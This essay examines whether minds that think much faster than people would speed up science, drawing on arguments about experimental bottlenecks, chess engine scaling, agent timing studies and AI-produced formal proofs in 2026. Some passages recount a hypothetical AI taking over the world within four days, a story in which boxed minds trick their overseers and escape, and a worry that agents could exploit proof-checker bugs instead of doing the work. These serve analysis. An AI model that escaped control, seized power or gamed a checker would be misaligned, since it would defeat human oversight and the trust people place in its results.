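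Kelly has kept the core of this view. In 2017, his *The AI Cargo Cult* listed several assumptions that lacked evidence, including the belief that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. By 2026, in *Three modes of cognition*, he accepted that AI systems already had far more book knowledge than people, but he treated "world sense", which comes from training on the real world, as a separate kind of cognition.

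Michael Anissimov replied to Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He agreed that science needs experiments, but said that researchers could run them faster or more efficiently, run many at once, or choose better ones. He suggested that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one would need a thousand. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the last, the work would take ten months instead of 83 years, even with no single experiment running faster. The numbers are only an illustration, and Anissimov gave no case in which better thinking had reduced the number of experiments by 99%.

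His historical evidence supports a much smaller factor. He estimated that innovation ran three or four times faster than usual during the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within six years. He admitted that this estimate was subjective, and it is probably too high, since Britain already had working radar stations before the war. Governments also paid for factories, test sites and many more staff, so the war years don't show what faster thinking alone would have done.

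### Speeding up the mind but not its surroundings

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished between speeding up an agent together with its environment and speeding up the agent alone. If both run a thousand times faster, every observation, thought and action still comes in the same order and proportions, so only an outsider could notice the difference. If only the agent speeds up, it can reason more about each observation, but it has fewer observations for each thought.

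Suppose an instrument gives one reading an hour. The fast mind has a thousand hours, or almost six weeks of non-stop thinking, to study each reading before the next one arrives. Over a calendar year it gets the same 8,760 readings as a slow mind would, so it should do at least as well. The extra thinking time adds a lot if the readings contain a pattern that is hard to find, and almost nothing if an hour was enough to find everything in them. A skill that takes practice, such as handling an unfamiliar material, would develop at about the pace of the practice.

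When the environment is itself a computation, as in a board game, the same chips can speed up both the AI and the game. If both run a thousand times faster, the AI finishes a thousand times as many games in the same period of real time, so its output increases in proportion to its speed.

The philosopher Anders Sandberg starts from the same point in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper on "time compression", his term for computers doing the same work in less time. He writes that if everything accelerated equally, there would be no change. He adds that a fast mind has trouble seeing and moving. A sensor that takes *f* samples a second of a signal with intensity *I* collects only *I*/*f* of energy in each sample. For example, a detector that catches 1,000 photons every millisecond gives a fairly steady reading, with random variation of about 3%. If a mind reads it a thousand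 times more often, it gets about one photon per reading, and the random variation is as large as the signal. The mind would have to add up many readings, which takes time, or use a brighter light.

Machinery is slower still. In the half second a robot arm takes to move, a processor running at a billion cycles a second completes 500 million of them. Small devices respond faster, and Sandberg concludes that fast computation suits small systems with strong signals better than large systems with weak ones. A faster controller might therefore help chemistry on a tiny chip a good deal but would help a telescope little.

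### Seven possible bottlenecks

Sandberg had raised the subject years earlier, after a workshop where some participants were sure that AI self-improvement would be fast and others were sure it would be slow. He asked a futurist mailing list what would limit its speed most, suggested seven factors, and asked how anyone could find out which mattered. Two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, replied in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that none of the seven was likely to prevent an AI from improving from human level to 100 or 1,000 times that level.

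| Sandberg's factor | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth; available investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working human-level AI | Well, judging by the data-centre boom, though money doesn't guarantee planning permission |
| Gathering empirical information | A cleverer experimenter finds faster experiments | In part |
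| Software complexity | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware | Poorly, because new hardware needs experiments and factories |
| Hardware demands | Needing a supercomputer would slow only the early stages | Plausibly, but the early stages could last years |
| Bandwidth | Research divides into parts that separate AIs can work on | Uncertain, since copies may duplicate each other's work |
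| Light-speed delays | Neurons signal so slowly that electronics has plenty of room to improve | Well |

Experiments are the hardest case, and Loosemore and Goertzel admitted that nobody can fully understand this factor in advance. Some physical experiments might resist being replaced by many shorter ones. But an experiment can look slow only because the experimenter hasn't thought of a better one. For example, people studying how chips form might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a smarter researcher might get the same information from tiny, quick experiments.

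Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument is that research laboratories are unlikely to have hit two unrelated limits at the same time. Laboratories are already limited by a shortage of good scientists, who are expensive, so Loosemore and Goertzel found it hard to believe that experiments were also running as fast as nature permits. They expected that if the world had twice as many scientists, some would invent faster experimental methods. They also noted that companies complain about the cost of research staff and never about nature being too slow.

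This is a good argument that today's experiments could be faster, but it doesn't show that experiments are only a minor constraint. A well-run laboratory with a fixed budget hires scientists until one more would add no more than the same money spent on equipment, so it is no coincidence that such a laboratory normally feels short of both. The complaints are also weak evidence, because a company has more reason to complain about salaries, which it can change, than about how fast cells divide.

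The argument also covers too small a range. Doubling the number of scientists might well lead to some faster methods, but Loosemore and Goertzel needed a hundredfold or thousandfold gain. As with the elasticity of substitution, a small increase in thinking helps by about the same amount whether the eventual ceiling is low or high. In their closing pages, they wrote that an AI at 1,000 times human level might produce a thousand years of science in one year, assuming that the speed of physical experiments did not become a significant factor. Kelly objects mainly to that assumption. A reader on the forum LessWrong similarly asked why Loosemore and Goertzel were so sure that more subjective time would greatly speed up discovery.

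### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky concedes more to the critics than one might expect in his longest treatment of speed, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report on whether AI could go on improving itself. He treats time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before someone else had discovered electricity and passed the knowledge on. Human neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second involves at most about a hundred steps in sequence. A processor from 2013 could run about 10^14 steps in a day, a hundred times the number of statements in a conversation that started 150,000 years ago and never paused.

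He then considers the objection that fast thinking is useless without fast senses and fast hands, and accepts it for some fields. High-energy physics has to wait for accelerators, and parts of astronomy have to wait for space telescopes. If astronomers thought twice as fast, they would just be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Smarter astronomers might get more out of existing data or ask better questions, but he sees no obvious way for speed alone to help. At the other extreme, progress in theoretical mathematics depended almost entirely on how fast people could think.

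Yudkowsky judges where most fields lie between these extremes by whether their laboratories close overnight. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their apparatus, but most other laboratories close so that the researchers can sleep. He infers that in most fields the researchers' brains are the main limit, and that people who never slept would speed up the work.

A laboratory that closes at night has instruments with spare time, but this supports only a modest gain from faster thinking. There are 168 hours in a week, so equipment that now runs for 40 of them could do at most 4.2 times as much work. Once it runs continuously, faster thinking can help only through better experiments or better equipment. Some experiments also continue while the laboratory is empty. Cell cultures keep growing overnight, and the next morning's work may require manual labor more than ideas,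 so the experiments would not necessarily finish much sooner if the staff thought faster.

Yudkowsky also argues that people have had little reason to build very fast instruments and robots, because slow human brains would still have held everything up. If thinking became fast and cheap, he says, a rational investor would put money into speeding up whatever was now slowest. This seems right, and it means that today's instruments are a poor guide to how quickly experiments could run in a world full of fast minds.

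He immediately gives the counterargument that building better instruments takes much longer than writing a better algorithm. He compares this delay to one in nuclear physics. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. The chain reaction couldn't grow without these late neutrons, so it doubled only every two minutes. If all the neutrons had been immediate, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Building new instruments could slow self-improving AI in a similar way, however fast the AI thinks.

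Yudkowsky, however, suggests that a fast mind might find a shortcut. He argued that if it could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon, and with it much faster tools. The first part has largely happened. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, became accurate enough to predict the structures of most single proteins. Six years later, the kind of nanotechnology he meant had not followed. This doesn't fully test his argument, because no superintelligence was available to use the predictions. But AlphaFold had also learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, so its success depended on many old experiments as well as on computation.

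Yudkowsky also objects to the usual picture of a fast mind as a spirit trapped in a statue, and thinks a better one is a whole fast civilisation in a box with slow Internet access. Its members would draw every inference they could from their data, plan each message carefully and, above all, look for quicker ways to affect the world. They could do many things in parallel, and they might find the wait maddening, though people outside might not think it long. In a footnote he imagines an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains of having waited twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins, which implies a mind nearly two million times faster than a person's. Four days leaves time for only one 72-hour protein order, so the plan would have to work the first time. Ten tries would take a month, about as long as he allows for a government to react.

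Yudkowsky defends fast minds for several pages but concludes that gains in hardware speed are unlikely to be a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and he thought an AI would rather spread onto existing computers than wait for a new generation of chips. Chips had also gained little serial speed since 2004. These reasons mattered more to him than experiments did. He had given up the speed explosion he believed in when he was young, but he still expected minds that think much faster than people to arrive at some point, perhaps through algorithms that need fewer steps in sequence.

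### How much a fast mind could infer from little data

The civilisation in the box first appeared in *That Alien Message*, a short story that Yudkowsky published in 2008 and told from inside the fast mind. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. After a month and a half, people have collected about 4.2 million bits, which form a single picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. By studying the pictures, people gradually work out the physics of the slow, rather unintelligent aliens who sent them and who are running humanity's universe on a computer. Humanity eventually tricks the aliens and escapes its box. This takes half a billion human years but only three alien days, so the humans live about 60 billion times faster than the aliens.

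Yudkowsky argues that people use very little of the information they have. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, as one hypothesis among others. Each bit of data can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. At that rate, twenty bits could pick out one possibility in a million. Yudkowsky thinks that even Einstein came nowhere near this limit.

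Anissimov's examples of overlooked inventions lend this some support. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, he says, but the first one on record flew in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, while microscopes and telescopes are far more recent. These cases suggest that we may already have the data for some discoveries. But we know in hindsight which ideas worked, and an ancient inventor would have had to pick them out from many that didn't.

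The most detailed objection comes from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. The first few frames of a video are very informative, but the hundredth falling apple adds almost nothing to the ninety-ninth. More data helps only if it bears on the question. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, and to an observer who knows nothing of the Earth, this counts against the theory that all masses attract. The force between two apples half a metre apart is around two trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a light breeze. In ten seconds, this attraction would move each apple about a billionth of a metre (titotal's figure, a tenth of that, is a mistake).

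To measure gravity between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind. Astronomers needed centuries of observations of Mercury, and photographs of starlight bending round the Sun during an eclipse, to choose relativity over Newton's theory. Titotal accepts that an AI could draw the conclusions from the same measurements much faster than people did, but not that it could do without them.

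Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than the one titotal mainly attacks. He said only that the superintelligence would consider relativity, not that it would believe it. The difference matters to the dispute over experiments because someone who wants to build a machine needs to know which hypothesis is true. The humans in the story also need evidence to choose between theories. The second picture counts strongly against one of the two leading theories, and the third forces a major revision of the other. Later the humans read a few of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments in them than the aliens had. Even after half a billion years of thought, they still rely on the aliens' laboratories and need an alien to mix the chemicals.

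As titotal says, a real AI would also start with far more than three frames of an apple. It would have the scientific literature and enormous stores of measurements that people have barely analysed. Nobody knows how many new discoveries these contain, and the number surely differs between fields.

### When an earlier answer is worth more

Even when a fast mind finds answers sooner, the benefit may be more or less than proportional to its speed. Sandberg lists several ways speed can be valuable, the simplest being that a faster process produces more in a given time. The value of the output rises in proportion to speed only if the extra output doesn't lower the price.

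In other cases the order of events matters. A doctor who diagnoses a disease before it becomes dangerous can do much more for the patient than one who diagnoses it a little late. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, which became possible only once detection and communication were fast enough. In such cases, extra speed doesn't help until it crosses a threshold, and speed far beyond the threshold adds little. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes ten days to compute. Running it ten times faster would still take a full day, which is too late. At twenty times the speed it would take twelve hours and become useful. At a thousand times the speed it would take under 15 minutes, which is more convenient than twelve hours but hardly fifty times as useful.

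Car airbags show the same pattern. The control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to inflate the airbag, and electronics could do this in the early 1970s. Since then, faster chips have mainly made the decision more sophisticated.

Competition can make tiny gains in speed valuable. Sandberg cites claims that being one millisecond ahead of other traders is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The fastest trader takes profits that would otherwise have gone to someone else, so this isn't evidence that society gains as much. A similar distinction applies to scientific discoveries. Sandberg credits Bostrom with the idea that a discovery's value is the value of having the answer earlier than it would otherwise have come. If another laboratory would have found the same cure a week later, the discovery's value is that of having the cure a week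 earlier.

Speed also matters when a controller has to keep up with what it controls. If someone steering a boat reacts too slowly, they overcorrect and the boat swings from side to side. Quicker reactions keep it on course, but once they are quick enough for the boat, making them a thousand times faster adds very little.

None of this helps when the AI lacks the information it needs. Sandberg points out that a decision can't sensibly be made until there is enough evidence for it, and that the slowest participant in an interaction sets the pace. A fast mind can always act earlier on weaker evidence, but it then accepts more risk to save time.

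### What would have to be measured

Much of the disagreement is about how many rounds of experiment a discovery needs and how that number falls as thinking increases. Researchers could test this with a finished series of experiments whose results an AI has never seen. The AI would request the results one at a time, in any order, and the researchers would count how many it needed to reach the right conclusion. They could repeat the test with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much thinking per result to see whether the number keeps falling or soon levels off. The test would probably understate the benefit of extra thinking, because the AI couldn't get results from experiments that the original scientists never ran.

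The length of each round needs a similar breakdown. A month's wait might include three days of cell growth and 27 days when a sample is in the post or in a queue. Money and better organisation could remove much of the 27 days, but shortening the three days would require a different experiment. Yudkowsky's point about closed laboratories would be more informative with a log of why each instrument was idle, which might be for lack of a decision, a technician or a sample.

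It would also help to know how long people take to build a faster instrument once it becomes worth paying for. If it usually takes weeks, Yudkowsky's fast civilisation would soon replace its slow connection. If it usually takes years, waiting for the instrument could take up most of the time needed for a discovery, even one that needs few rounds of experiments.

Yudkowsky himself asked for something like this in 2013. He wanted each side to write down its curve for the returns on extra thinking, so that historical evidence could count against some of the curves. That evidence is seriously limited, because no human researcher has ever thought a thousand times faster than another. Researchers can vary how much an AI thinks over that range while holding the experiments fixed.

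## Game programs and language models on faster chips

For decades, chess programmers have run a simple version of that test by giving one copy of a program more thinking time than another and having the two play. It is simple because chess takes little besides thinking. Language models are a more complicated case because they now do much of their work by running other programs and waiting for the output.

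A faster chip lets a game program either do the same calculation in less time or calculate more in the usual time. At ten times the speed, the first option gives ten times as many moves an hour. The second gives better moves, but how much better has to be measured.

### What a doubling of speed is worth in chess

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points in a match, where a win counts one and a draw a half. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected share is

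1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With no gap the share is 50%. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points gives 91%.

Doubling a program's thinking time has the same effect as doubling its speed and is easier to arrange. In *Doubling of time control*, a tester known as fastgm matched Komodo 9.3, a strong chess program of the mid-2010s, against a copy of itself with twice as long to think. The tester then doubled both times and repeated the match, with 3,000 games per match.

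| Speed compared with the start | Elo gained in the latest doubling | Expected score against the version half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 144 | 70% |
| 4× | 133 | 68% |
| 8× | 112 | 66% |
| 16× | 101 | 64% |
| 32× | 93 | 63% |
| 64× | 73 | 60% |
| 128× | 59 | 58% |
| 256× | 51 | 57% |

The gains add up to 766 points, enough for the fastest version to score about 99% against the slowest. But each doubling takes twice as much extra computation as the one before and adds fewer points. In the last match, fastgm's faster copy used about 50 seconds a move and looked 29.9 half-moves ahead on average, compared with 25 seconds and 28.0 half-moves for the slower copy.

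Some of the decline comes from draws. Strong programs make few losing mistakes, so even a better player often has none to exploit, and the rating gap shrinks even though play has improved. In *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish chess project, testers matched Stockfish 17 against the older Stockfish 14, then gave the older version four times as long. From ordinary openings, the extra time added about 98 Elo in ten-second games and 52 in one-minute games. From lopsided openings, which produce fewer draws, it added about 124 and 76. Draws therefore reduce the measured gain, but the gain shrinks in longer games with either type of opening.

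Stockfish gained more from better programming than from a doubling of speed. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about 16 times as long in one-minute games.

The same collection directly compares serial speed with throughput. In an older set of one-minute games, Stockfish gained 218 Elo when given eight times as long, and 179 Elo when it searched on eight processor threads for the normal time. The extra time helped more than the extra threads, as Grace's example of the online search suggests, but not by much, because a chess search can be divided fairly well among threads.

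At the top end, the gains may be close to zero. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which draws on more than 110,000 games, found that the gain per doubling almost flattens out, although only a few hundred games used the largest searches. Blass (2026), writing on a computer chess forum in March 2026 in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, estimated that a doubling used to add about 70 Elo (an expected score of 60%) but adds almost nothing for today's top programs. This estimate is an opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the trend.

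Faster hardware can't improve a game program that already plays perfectly. Hutter, who separated speeding up a mind from speeding up its surroundings, uses tic-tac-toe as an example. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so an ordinary computer can check every game in well under a second and never lose. A computer a million times faster plays no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy in theory, but finding it would take far too much computation, so extra speed can still help a little.

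Extra speed can also be useless when a task is too hard. Blass imagined a game that ends after 20 moves, where the winner depends on whether the number of possible continuations is odd or even. If working that out takes 24 hours, a program given two hours to think plays no better than a program given one hour.

### How AlphaZero turned computing power into skill

So far the program has stayed the same while its speed changed, but a program that learns can also use the extra speed to improve. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that began with the rules of chess and random moves.

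AlphaZero's neural network takes a position as input, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses these estimates to explore the most promising lines, and it usually picks a better move than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays against itself this way, and training adjusts the network towards the search's choices and the actual results. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

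DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play AlphaZero's training games and 64 newer ones to train its network. In nine hours AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, about 1,400 a second. At an hour a game, one person would need 5,000 years of nonstop play. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, and the finished version won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against it. That is a lead of about 100 Elo, though the two programs ran on very different hardware.

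This worked so directly because the opponent, the board and the referee were all programs that faster chips could speed up too. More chips would not have helped quite as much as faster ones. They could have produced games sooner, but the 700,000 training steps had to run one after another, since each started from the network the previous step produced.

Once trained, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured how far computation in training can replace computation during play in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Ten times as much computation in training could cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15.

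Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Below the level of perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo, and a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Doubling computation therefore roughly doubled the odds of winning, to about 2 to 1, whereas Komodo's last doubling gave odds of only about 4 to 3. The gains stopped at perfect play. Making the board one row larger raised that limit, but reaching it took seven times as much computation.

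Few tasks outside games have rules that a computer can apply perfectly using almost no computation. A program that learned by designing drugs, for example, would need either a real laboratory or a simulation accurate enough to replace one.

### Why chip clock rate is not thinking speed

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from when Nvidia's A100 and H100 were the standard AI chips, explains why people are wrong to infer an AI's thinking speed from its chip's clock speed. Brain cells typically fire between one and a hundred times a second, while the clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, so people sometimes conclude that AI thinks ten million times faster than they do.

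A tick is far too short for any useful step of thought. On an A100, reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and even the smallest takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, a typical large model passes its calculation through about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order:

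100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

At 20 milliseconds per token, a model can generate 50 tokens a second for one user. It can't start the next token until it has finished the last, because each token depends on all those before it. The chip can serve many other users during the same 20 milliseconds, but that raises only its total throughput, not the speed of any one response.

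In the discussion below the essay, its author converted 50 tokens a second to roughly 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one for a person typing quickly. So the model writes about 20 times faster than a person, while a computer multiplies numbers at least ten billion times faster. The essay also compared the total computation done by brains and chips, and concluded that models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. That seems too strong, since a 20-fold lead in writing is large, though far smaller than a ten-million-fold one.

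The limit of 50 is also more economic than physical. If all 200 multiplications took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second, but most of the chip's capacity would be idle. A commenter who works on AI chips imagined a machine with a separate circuit for each of a model's 175 billion connections, and estimated that it could run about a million times faster than a brain but would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. The essay's author doubted that signals could cross so much silicon quickly enough.

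### Speeds and prices in 2026

The estimate has held up well for ordinary services. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured five models on scientific tasks and found median speeds of 70 to 127 tokens a second. The fastest was the smallest, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), and the slowest was a Qwen model with 397 billion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 84 tokens a second. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. Median speeds were about 47 and 34 tokens a second, and the models had long conversations to process at every step.

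Engineers can get more speed by splitting each multiplication across chips, as in the scientific tasks, where the largest Qwen model ran on eight H100s. They can also store numbers less precisely, or build models that use only part of their network for each token (17 billion of 397 billion parameters in that Qwen model). Another method is speculative decoding, in which a faster process predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. Chips have improved greatly since the A100, but the models in these studies still run at about the speed the essay predicted. Developers seem to have used much of the improvement for better models and cheaper service, similar to what Amodei observed in 2024.

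At Claude Sonnet 5's list price of $10 per million tokens written, an hour of continuous writing at 84 tokens a second costs about $3. An agent costs more to run because it also rereads its conversation at each step, and that reading is billed too. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, output made up 11% of the estimated cost and rereading earlier text made up 60%. The average request cost about a dollar.

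### What longer thinking buys

A faster model can do more thinking before a deadline. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of its thinking. This resembles the early part of the chess curve. Recent results for agents, which also use tools, are less regular.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* compared short and long time limits on tasks such as predicting how RNA folds. The largest Qwen model typically scored about 0.87, and its average score rose by 0.025 with the longer limit. The smallest model's average fell by 0.067. Part of that fall is misleading, because a longer limit lets weak attempts finish and count towards the average. Among set-ups that finished at least three times under every limit, the smallest model scored about the same under both. For Claude Sonnet 5, though, the time limit had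 a larger effect than any other setting tested, including how much the agent was told about its tools.

Extra time helps an agent little if its plan is bad. In one test, Qwen agents had to answer 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. Their underlying model could answer 94% correctly by itself, but in all 180 runs the agents passed the questions to a specialist medical model that answered only 42% correctly, and used its answers. The best valid run scored 49%, and the time limit made almost no difference to the scores.

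Feedback helped much more than extra time. When researchers gave the middle-sized Qwen model a tool that scored its draft against the correct answers, its average on the scientific tasks rose from 0.82 to 0.92, whereas a longer time limit without the tool had lowered its score slightly. Real scientists have no such answer key, but the comparison supports the critics' point that information can help more than additional thought.

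More thinking can still reduce the number of steps a task takes. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemma 4 on data analysis tasks with its thinking mode on and off. It averaged 18 turns with thinking and 109 without. Anissimov hoped for this effect in science, where better thinking would mean fewer experiments. But the sixfold difference came largely from one failure: without thinking, the model kept attempting the same kind of file edit, and about 95% of its 2,757 edits failed. Qwen's results with and without thinking were much closer.

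### Time spent waiting for tools and people

An agent normally writes a request to a tool, such as a web search or a test of some code, and then stops until the result comes back. The number of tokens an agent writes is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared a Qwen model answering competition mathematics problems directly with the same model working as an agent, and the agent wrote 25% fewer tokens but took 50% longer.

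Several groups have measured how agents divide their time. *SPORK* (2026) reports that waiting took 16% of the total time for tasks with simulated company databases and 37% for web browsing. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that the model's reasoning took only 40–45% of coding agents' time on each task, while tools and software startup took the rest. Amdahl's formula can be used with such shares to calculate the gain from faster text generation alone.

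| Source and type of work | Time spent generating | Whole task, generation 10× faster | Generation instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPORK*, company databases | 84% | 4.1× | 6.3× |
| Yuan and colleagues, assistant tasks with web searches | about 71% | 2.8× | 3.5× |
| *SPORK*, web browsing | 63% | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| *AgentCgroup*, coding | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7× | 1.7–1.8× |
| Zhu and colleagues, coding in daily use | 41% | 1.6× | 1.7× |
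| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Claude Sonnet 5 on science | 27% | 1.3× | 1.4× |

Generating text ten times faster would make the agent less than five times faster in all of these cases. The shares vary so much partly because the tools differ and partly because some of the models ran on slower hardware, where generation takes up more of the total time. As models get faster, waiting will take up a growing share. For example, the web-browsing agent now waits 37% of the time, but it would wait about 85% of the time if generation were ten times faster.

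However, much of this waiting is computation. The science agents were mostly running code, often other AI models on separate chips, so faster chips throughout the system would shorten the wait too. In the coding logs, only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they took 85% of tool time. If most of those were builds, tests and experiments on a computer, better hardware or better-planned tests could shorten them considerably. An agent can also work on something else while a tool runs. Web pages on someone else's server and programs that have to wait for a fixed period are harder to speed up.

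Agents spend much longer waiting for people. Zhu and colleagues found that 92% of the time in a coding session passed while the agent waited for its user, who might be reading the code, deciding what to do next or taking a break. Generation took up 41% of the remaining 8%, so even instant generation would shorten the whole session by only about 3%. Generation ten times faster would cut the average request from 4.3 minutes to about 2.7, but the agent would still have to wait for its next instruction. A developer can use the gaps by running several agents at once, which increases throughput until there is more output than one person can review.

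## Mathematics: proofs in days and the people who must check them

Mathematicians can work without laboratories, factories or planning permission, so their field shows what happens when physical bottlenecks are absent. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems much faster than most mathematicians had expected. People still have to decide which results to trust, read and build on, and they haven't sped up nearly as much.

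### Eleven days for Fermat

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise it, which means rewriting the proof in a language called Lean so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians expected this to take years. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days, in a project that began in August 2026.

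Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. They proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. Staff occasionally told the agents what to work on next, but according to Anthropic's technical report, the staff wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

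The agents produced about six billion tokens. At 84 tokens a second, the speed of Claude Sonnet 5 on scientific tasks, a single agent would have needed more than two years, so most of the speed came from throughput. At first the job didn't divide well, because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that records which theorems depend on which and stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Once the agents have fixed a statement, one can use it while another is still proving it, which lets them work on successive steps of a proof in parallel.

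This was fairly safe because the agents were following a published proof, and nearly everything they assumed was true. In original research, some assumed steps turn out to be false, and any work that depends on them is wasted.

In October, Axiom Math formalised a much longer argument, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic units of the algebra of symmetry. The human proof fills some 15,000 pages in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, completed the formalisation in 24 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

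### New proofs

Those projects checked arguments that people had already made. In November AI systems also produced new proofs of two famous conjectures.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use those zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a related result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the attempt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof he had produced with Claude.

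Alpöge guided the AI much more than the Fermat team did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. By contrast, OpenAI had released hundreds of results at once in October, most of them from a single prompt. Torres puts the number at 377, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts it at 706. Williams also says few people expected the Riemann proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050.

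Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. The determinant and the permanent of a matrix have almost the same formula. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix, and the new proofs show that this is not true of the permanent over ordinary numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions.

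### What a proof checker contributes

Lean's core, the kernel, is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. An agent that makes a mistake finds out when it next runs the checker, instead of months later from a referee. Unlike the tool that scored the science agents' drafts, which needed the correct answers, Lean can check a proof without another one to compare it with.

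Writing a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it, used to be the hard part of formal verification. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observed on his blog, Computational Complexity, in September 2026 that people no longer need to write Lean themselves because AI can generate it.

Wiles's experience shows how long checking can take without a computer. He presented his proof in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to repair it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor.

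The Riemann proof passed its checks in about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified four things, matching questions that Buzzard had published the week before the release. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two comparison programs confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

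Proof checkers are programs too, and people using AI found a spate of bugs in them in 2026. Some worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the community used it to check the Riemann proof.

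People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, they would have to read only a few lines, however long the proof is. A theorem about newly invented concepts would take more work to check, because someone would have to read every definition the statement relies on.

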